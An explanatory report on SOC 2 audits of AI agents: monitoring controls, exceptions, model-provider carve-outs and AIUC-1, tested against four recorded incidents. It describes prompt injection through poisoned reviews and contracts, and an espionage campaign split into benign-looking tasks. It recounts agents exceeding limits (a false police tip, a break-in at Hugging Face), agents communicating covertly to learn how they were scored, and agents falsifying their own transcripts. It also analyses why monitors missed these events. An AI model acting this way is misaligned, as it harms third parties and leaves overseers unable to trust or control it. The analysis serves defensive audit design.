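An *exception* is a case where the auditor finds that a control did not operate as the company described it. A six-hour delay before a review is therefore an exception for a company that promised a review within four hours, but not for one that promised a review within a day.

| What the auditor finds | Is it an exception? |
|---|---|
| An engineer reviewed a tool-call alert after six hours, and the limit is four | Yes |
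| A reviewer closed an alert without recording a finding | Yes |
| An engineer raised a threshold without approval | Yes |
| The detector stopped for a weekend, and nobody noticed | Yes |
| The detector stopped for an hour, and staff restarted it and scored the missed sessions, as the written procedure requires | Usually not |
| The detector scored an attack below the approved threshold | Not by itself, but it raises a question about the design |
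| A reviewer read the trace and reached the wrong conclusion | It depends on the reason |

Exceptions appear in the auditor's test results, but one exception does not automatically lead to an unfavourable opinion. The auditor considers how often the control failed, why, and whether another control made up for it. If one review in a sample of 25 was late, the true share of late reviews could be as high as about 18%, so the auditor may decide to test more alerts.

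A missed attack is different, because a control can operate as described and still miss one. A SOC 2 opinion gives *reasonable assurance*, which is less than a guarantee. In the ContractPod report, the auditor warns that controls "may not always operate effectively" and mentions human error and deliberate circumvention. When the support agent's company set its prompt threshold, the detector caught 40% of planted attacks, so the company expects it to miss more than half of similar ones. The poisoned review was one of those misses. The detector still operated as described if it applied the approved threshold to that review.

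The auditor must still judge whether the design is suitable. A detector with a 40% detection rate would be hard to defend as the only protection for customers' orders, but much easier to defend if a second detector holds suspicious emails, as happened here. The company's response to a miss also matters. If a second poisoned review succeeds in the same way three months later and the company has changed nothing, the auditor has good evidence of a weak design.

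Sunday's approval is harder to classify. If the access log shows that the reviewer never opened the trace, the auditor has found an exception, because the control requires someone to read it. If the reviewer read the trace and misunderstood it, the review did take place, but the auditor would want to know whether the reviewer was suitably trained and how many alerts were in the queue that day. In either case, the company may have to disclose the incident, because the system description in a SOC 2 report, where customers will look first, covers significant incidents.

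### What two published reports contain

Few SOC 2 reports are public, because auditors restrict their use to customers, business partners, regulators and others who know enough about the service to interpret them. Two Type 2 reports available online come from companies with AI products. ContractPod's report covers the year to September 2024. The company's product includes Leah, an AI contract analyst that reads contracts for key dates and obligations and enters them in the customer's records. The other report covers calendar year 2024 and comes from Unravel Data, whose software monitors the performance of customers' data applications.

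For CC7.2, ContractPod lists 24 controls of its own and Unravel Data lists 25. The two lists are nearly identical:

| Kind of control | ContractPod | Unravel Data | What the auditor inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General monitoring software, including alerts above a threshold | 2 | 2 | Settings and example alerts |
| Account lockouts and audit logs | 11 | 12 | Settings and example log extracts |
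| Intrusion prevention on the network | 2 | 2 | Network diagram, settings and an example alert |
| Antivirus software | 3 | 3 | Settings |
| Limits on removable media, such as USB drives | 1 | 1 | Policy, and settings at ContractPod |
| Software that detects changes to program files | 2 | 2 | The software and an example alert |
| Policies on unknown components and incident response | 2 | 2 | The policies |
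| Annual management review of incidents | 1 | 1 | Meeting minutes |

The auditors noted no exceptions for these controls. No CC7.2 entry in either report mentions prompts, tool calls or model outputs. ContractPod's application logs record "user activity and system events", which might include Leah's activity, but the entry does not specify. Both companies have software that alerts staff when something exceeds a threshold, but neither entry gives the threshold.

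The tests mostly establish that tools were in place with suitable settings. One example alert shows that a tool can send alerts, but it doesn't show that anyone analysed the others. Under CC7.3, Unravel Data's auditor inspected the tickets for a sample of incidents, which was the closest any of the auditors came to following cases to their outcome. Staff had already decided that these cases were serious, so an alert that someone wrongly dismissed, as on Sunday, would not be in that sample.

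Some of the controls are also worded so loosely that a company could hardly fail them. Both companies keep network audit logs "for review when needed". An auditor can confirm that the logs exist, but a company would comply even if nobody read them all year. The support agent's four-hour rule makes exceptions more likely for its company, but gives customers far more information.

Two reports are too few to represent the industry, and these two are not independent. Both auditors' letters come from Tampa, Florida, and share most of their wording, so A-LIGN probably wrote both. Both periods also ended well before the AICPA proposed its points of focus on AI. Unravel Data's customers install the software on their own systems, and its list of primary software names no language model, so the lack of entries on prompts is unsurprising. The same gap is more worrying at ContractPod, because a contract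 from the other side in a negotiation could contain hidden instructions for Leah, much like the poisoned review, and the listed controls give customers no particular reason to think anyone would notice.

### When another company supplies the model

A *subservice organisation* is a supplier whose controls a company depends on to keep its own commitments. SOC 2 allows two ways to handle one. Under the *inclusive method*, the system description covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them along with the company's. Under the *carve-out method*, the description names the service and the kinds of controls the supplier should have, but the auditor doesn't test them. Control Institute's *Boundaries of the System* explains that the auditor's opinion doesn't cover anything outside the system's boundaries.

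The inclusive method would give customers more information, but a small company can rarely use it for a rented model. The provider would have to take part in the examination, and a provider with thousands of business customers is unlikely to admit an auditor from each. Instead, the company usually reads the provider's own SOC 2 report.

ContractPod carves out Microsoft Azure, which hosts its service. For CC7.2, the controls it expects from Azure all concern physical access to data centres, such as guards, badge readers and visitor checks. The description names OpenAI as one of the technologies behind Leah, and the software list includes both OpenAI and Anthropic under "Large Language Model Services". But ContractPod doesn't treat either company as a subservice organisation, so it lists no controls that it expects from them. The report covers confidentiality, so a customer would reasonably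 want to know whether contract text reaches these two companies, how long they keep it and who can read it.

Carving out a model provider can leave part of the service unexamined. The provider's SOC 2 report may cover its servers and its employees' access to data, but not whether the model follows instructions contained in a product review. If the support agent's company also treats the model's behaviour as the provider's responsibility, no auditor examines it. The company should carve out the provider's servers, but monitor the agent's prompts, tool calls and outputs and keep them within the scope of its own examination.

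SOC 2 reports also list *complementary user entity controls*, which customers must run for the company's controls to work as intended. ContractPod lists nine. Its customers must immediately report suspected breaches, including compromised accounts. They must also review the system's input and output for completeness and accuracy, which makes them responsible for catching Leah's mistakes. That may be reasonable for lawyers who have the contract in front of them, but ContractPod also advertises large time savings in contract review.

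For the support agent, the duties could fall like this:

| Event | Model provider | Company | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Announces it and keeps the old version available for a while | Runs its fixed test prompts and restarts the affected baselines | Reports odd answers that shoppers complain about |
| Instructions hidden in a review | Trains the model to resist them | Detects the attack, holds the email and investigates | Removes the review and informs affected shoppers |
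| Abuse from many accounts | Monitors its own traffic and may suspend the company | Watches the flag rate and blocks accounts | Passes on complaints |

The company should put the provider's and the shops' duties in its contracts, since a sentence in a SOC 2 report doesn't oblige anyone else to act. A shop has no access to the traces, so the company can't reasonably expect it to notice fifty stolen orders.

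### Controls and safe outputs

A clean SOC 2 report does not prove that an AI agent is safe. A company can pass every test described above and still sell an agent that gives harmful answers. The auditor's opinion covers the system description and the controls, but does not include a detection rate or the share of shoppers who received someone else's address. ContractPod's examination left out processing integrity, the category that covers accuracy, so even repeated errors in reading contract dates might not have affected the opinion.

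One answer is that evidence about controls is valuable even though SOC 2 was never meant to certify a product. Nobody can test every output of a language model, but a company that reads its alerts promptly is more likely to discover a harmful output and stop the next one. Companies can also narrow the gap by including a performance target in the control. The support agent's company could commit to planting 200 attacks every quarter and investigating whenever the prompt detector catches fewer than 70. The auditor would then test whether the company kept these commitments, and the results would give customers some idea of how well the detector works.

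In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint assurance that goes further. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). As published in 2025, AIUC-1 included requirements to detect adversarial inputs, restrict unsafe tool calls, monitor outputs across categories of risk and log the model's activity. These correspond closely to the three signals. A company with working detectors for all three would already have much of the evidence, though it would still have to choose its own baselines and thresholds.

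AIUC-1 also involves testing the product directly. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform, aIQ Capture, had become certified after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection. An ordinary SOC 2 examination lacks this kind of evidence. But even many tests can leave considerable uncertainty about any one kind of attack. Suppose 150 of the 900 tests were prompt injections and none succeeded. Similar attacks could still succeed about 2% of the time, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

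Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, reports that the standard changes every quarter to keep up with new research, capabilities and incidents. Frequent updates are useful because attacks change quickly, but a twelve-month SOC 2 period could span four or five versions of AIUC-1, so a customer needs to know which version the tests followed. Buyers comparing the two parts of the joint assurance should also consider that AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, whereas the accounting profession governs SOC 2.

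The AICPA's other project, the November 2026 proposal that O'Bannon reports, would update the criteria for writing the system description. Both published reports follow the 2018 version. Because the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description meets the criteria, stricter criteria could force companies to disclose more. A good description of the support agent would name the model's supplier, list the four tools and the limits on each, and summarise what the company counts as an anomaly. ContractPod's description mentions the language models only in two lines of a software list and a short passage about Leah.

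Better descriptions would help buyers ask better questions before signing a contract. They would not make outputs safer, and an auditor could confirm that a description is accurate without testing any prompts. A company can describe its agent in this much detail without waiting for the final text, because the current criteria don't prevent it.

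## Recorded incidents tested against the definition

All the attacks and faults so far come from a hypothetical support agent, which makes it easy to choose ones that the three signals can reveal. Four real incidents are a harder test. Two occurred in a service that customers were using. In one, hackers ran an espionage campaign through Anthropic's Claude, and in the other, three faults made Claude's answers worse. The remaining two occurred during internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI.

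The test assumes that each company had written the three entries, for unusual prompts, unexpected tool calls and a changed flag rate, and had built the baselines from its own traffic. The companies describe what happened but have not published full logs, so any claim that a detector would have raised an alert is an inference. Anyone who knows how an attack looked can invent a statistic that would have caught it, so it is fairer to apply the entries as written before considering what an extra entry would have added. The incidents can show what a detector would miss, but not how many false alerts it would raise in an ordinary week.

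### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Its investigation found that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). A handful of the attempts succeeded.

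Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude's part took one to four hours and the human part took two to ten minutes. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected the figure the next day.

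The attackers' software split each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and combined the results across sessions. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the campaign reached and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown, but detection and response together came too late for some targets.

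The three entries would probably have raised no useful alert. Programmers and honest security testers routinely ask Claude Code to scan a server or check a password, so most of the prompts would have resembled past ones. Legitimate tests also often run one scan after another, so the order of the tool calls would have looked familiar. Even if a safety classifier flagged some of the outputs, one group's requests would be too small a share of Claude's traffic to change the overall flag rate much. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, which suggests the earlier versions had missed at least part of the campaign.

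An extra entry for requests per account would have had a better chance of detecting the attack. Suppose 99.9% of accounts make fewer than 2,000 requests an hour. An account that makes two a second would pass that number in about 17 minutes. But if the attackers spread the same requests evenly over ten accounts, each would make only 720 an hour, and none would trigger an alert. A large customer whose automated code checks run all day could also exceed the limit. A cumulative sum for each account would reflect both the rate and duration of the activity, which fits Anthropic's explanation better than a simple limit does.

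Anthropic also reports a large imbalance between the data Claude received and the text it wrote, and takes this as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen data. A company could watch for this without storing prompts by using the ratio of output to input tokens from OWASP's draft. But a programmer who asks Claude to read a large codebase and fix one line would produce a similar imbalance, so the ratio is better as supporting evidence than as a detector on its own.

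### Three faults that degraded Claude

Three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, not an attacker, caused the second incident. They made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Deployed on 4 September and extended to other platforms afterwards |
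| Wrong characters appeared in answers, such as Thai words in English text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers made it much worse, and at the peak, in one hour on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some were affected much more than others because once a request had reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

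Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the rise with that day's traffic change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

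Anthropic attributes part of the delay to its reliance on noisy evaluations. Suppose an evaluation marks 5% of answers from healthy servers as bad and 20% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall share marked as bad rises from 5% to 5.12%, and it takes about 300,000 answers for that rise to reach three standard deviations. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the share rises to 7.4%, and about 740 answers are enough.

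Grouping the answers by server would have revealed the fault with far fewer answers. On the wrong servers alone, 20% of the answers in the example are bad, so a few dozen would be enough. The company would have to log which group of servers handled each request, a field that none of the three detectors otherwise needs. The evaluation would also have to go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run its quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and gives the routing fault as an example of what this should catch.

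Anthropic's privacy rules caused further delay. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault. Under a 30-day limit on stored text, as suggested for the support agent, investigators on 12 September would also have had no text from the first eight days of the routing fault.

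None of the three entries would likely have raised an alert. The faults changed the answers, so users' first prompts would have looked normal. A Thai greeting or a syntax error doesn't violate a safety policy, so the flag rate would have stayed about the same. The tool-call detector had a slightly better chance. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent usually recovers by editing a file again or repeating a test, so the number of repeated edits per session might have risen even when the final answer was correct. But those steps are common, and the entry as written reports only rare ones.

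A simple rule could have caught the wrong characters. It would report any answer in a script that appears nowhere in the conversation, unless the user had asked for a translation. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

A company that used Claude through the API would have had even less evidence of the fault. Its log would presumably have shown the same model name throughout. At the initial misrouting rate, an hourly test with a one-letter prompt would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and a single odd result is easy to dismiss as noise. The support agent's company sends 400 fixed test prompts each night. About three of them would have gone to the wrong servers at first, and 64 at the peak rate, but those prompts reveal only faults that change the flag rate.

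On the broad reading of "errors", the definition should cover this incident even though nobody attacked the service. To do so, it would need a fourth signal, such as the rate of user complaints, which in this case changed weeks before Anthropic identified a cause.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of actions that its models had taken against its intentions during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

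- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the cases involved US federal, state or local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency. The company reports that the cases had minimal real-world effect and considers them much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed earlier that year.

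Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. One of the forms it submitted was for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

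Philadelphia's police department said the tip was dated 18 July and had not reached investigators because a filter had marked it as spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The three entries would probably have missed this incident. The model's task was to act on web pages, so it presumably submitted forms after reading a page much more often than 1 in 1,000 times. The prompt detector covers retrieved text, but random web pages vary so widely in subject that a page about a homicide might not stand out. The tip was polite and vague, so a safety classifier would have had to recognize that a language model cannot have seen anyone on a street. Even then, one flagged output would not have noticeably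 changed the flag rate.

Ordinary code that held every form submission for a person's approval would have stopped the tip, without a model having to judge whether a false witness statement counts as "destructive". If a test required thousands of submissions, the company could send them to copies of the websites.

Anthropic's earlier searches of its records show how the *population* in a definition affects which incidents are found. After a series of break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had access. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside investigator,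 and identified a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had examined those records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that matched. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before the reported discovery of the police tip. The tip is consistent with this result because Anthropic considers it less serious than the break-ins, but a search designed to find break-ins is not a reliable way to find invented witness statements.

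Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that offline monitoring, which examines sessions after they happen, now covers most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It could greatly shorten a 72-day delay, but it would not stop a tip from being sent, because sending one takes only seconds.

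### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

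METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal server for software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident, so the following dates come mostly from OpenAI's own technical report. The software company ElcomSoft describes Hugging Face's 16 July announcement.

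| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in late June |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test and its message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
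| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server failed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, and took it offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was | OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in with its own tests |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its internal systems | It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident on 21 July |

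The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, eight days after they first got in and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The delay is 22 days if counted from the 27 June alert.

In this case monitoring worked better than analysis. A tool had raised an alert two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the responders had found the message board. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

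The written definition might have helped with the second half of CC7.2, because it requires an owner and a recorded finding for each alert. A note from 27 June about agents sharing messages through the package server would have been relevant on 5 July, when that server failed. But a recorded finding is useful only if someone with the authority to stop a test reads it, so the definition should name that person.

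The definition would probably have raised more alerts after the tests resumed. The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent, while an agent only installing software would presumably contact the package server a few times. Counting package server requests per session could have revealed the problem on the first evening, when more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours. The tool-call entry is less certain to have worked. Its 30-day baseline would have included late June and early July, when agents were already misusing the server, so some of this misuse might have counted as normal.

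Baselines are also a weak defence in a hacking test, because agents are supposed to scan networks and try unusual commands. That may be why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run in June. A fixed rule, such as one banning internet contact and messages between agents, would have made the decision easier.

The agents' records were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined by making one command look like another, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale. A detector that reads only an agent's own transcript could still miss an important command, so the company should record tool calls where the agent cannot alter the record.

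METR's figures also have limits. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, its investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had left them out of these tests to measure what the models could do without them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to check it, so this conclusion is the company's own assessment.

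### Internal tests and the SOC 2 boundary

The police tip and the Hugging Face break-in both began in internal testing, which may fall outside the system that a SOC 2 report describes. OpenAI reports that its incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. If the system description covered only those products, the auditor would have no reason to sample the 27 June alert, and readers could not tell from a clean opinion how OpenAI handled it.

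In the same break-in, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. An auditor whose SOC 2 examination covered those systems would have to treat the break-in as unauthorised access from outside, one of the six kinds of trouble the AICPA already lists.

A company should decide whether a test environment belongs within the boundary by what it can reach. If the support agent's company tries out a new system prompt on a copy of the agent with a working `send_email` tool, a mistake can send a real shopper's order details to a stranger. The company can either give the copy simulated tools or monitor it like the live agent. If it chooses simulated tools, it should check that they are cut off from real systems. In the four break-ins that Anthropic reviewed in September, staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation without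 internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

| Incident | Signal that moved | Delay | Who noticed | Detector most likely to raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | Number and persistence of requests | Unknown, because Anthropic gives no start date | Anthropic | An extra count of requests per account; probably none of the three entries |
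| Three faults in Claude, 2025 | User complaints | About three weeks until the investigation, and 38 days until Anthropic announced the causes | Users | A complaint rate or quality tests for each group of servers; probably none of the three entries |
| False police tip, 2026 | A form submission, which was probably routine in that test | 72 days, according to press reports | Anthropic, in its stored logs | A rule that holds form submissions; probably none of the three entries |
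| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Network scanning, then heavy use of the package server | 8 days from the first entry, and 22 from the first security alert | OpenAI's monitors noticed early signs; Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first | The existing network alert; a count of package-server requests; possibly the tool-call entry |
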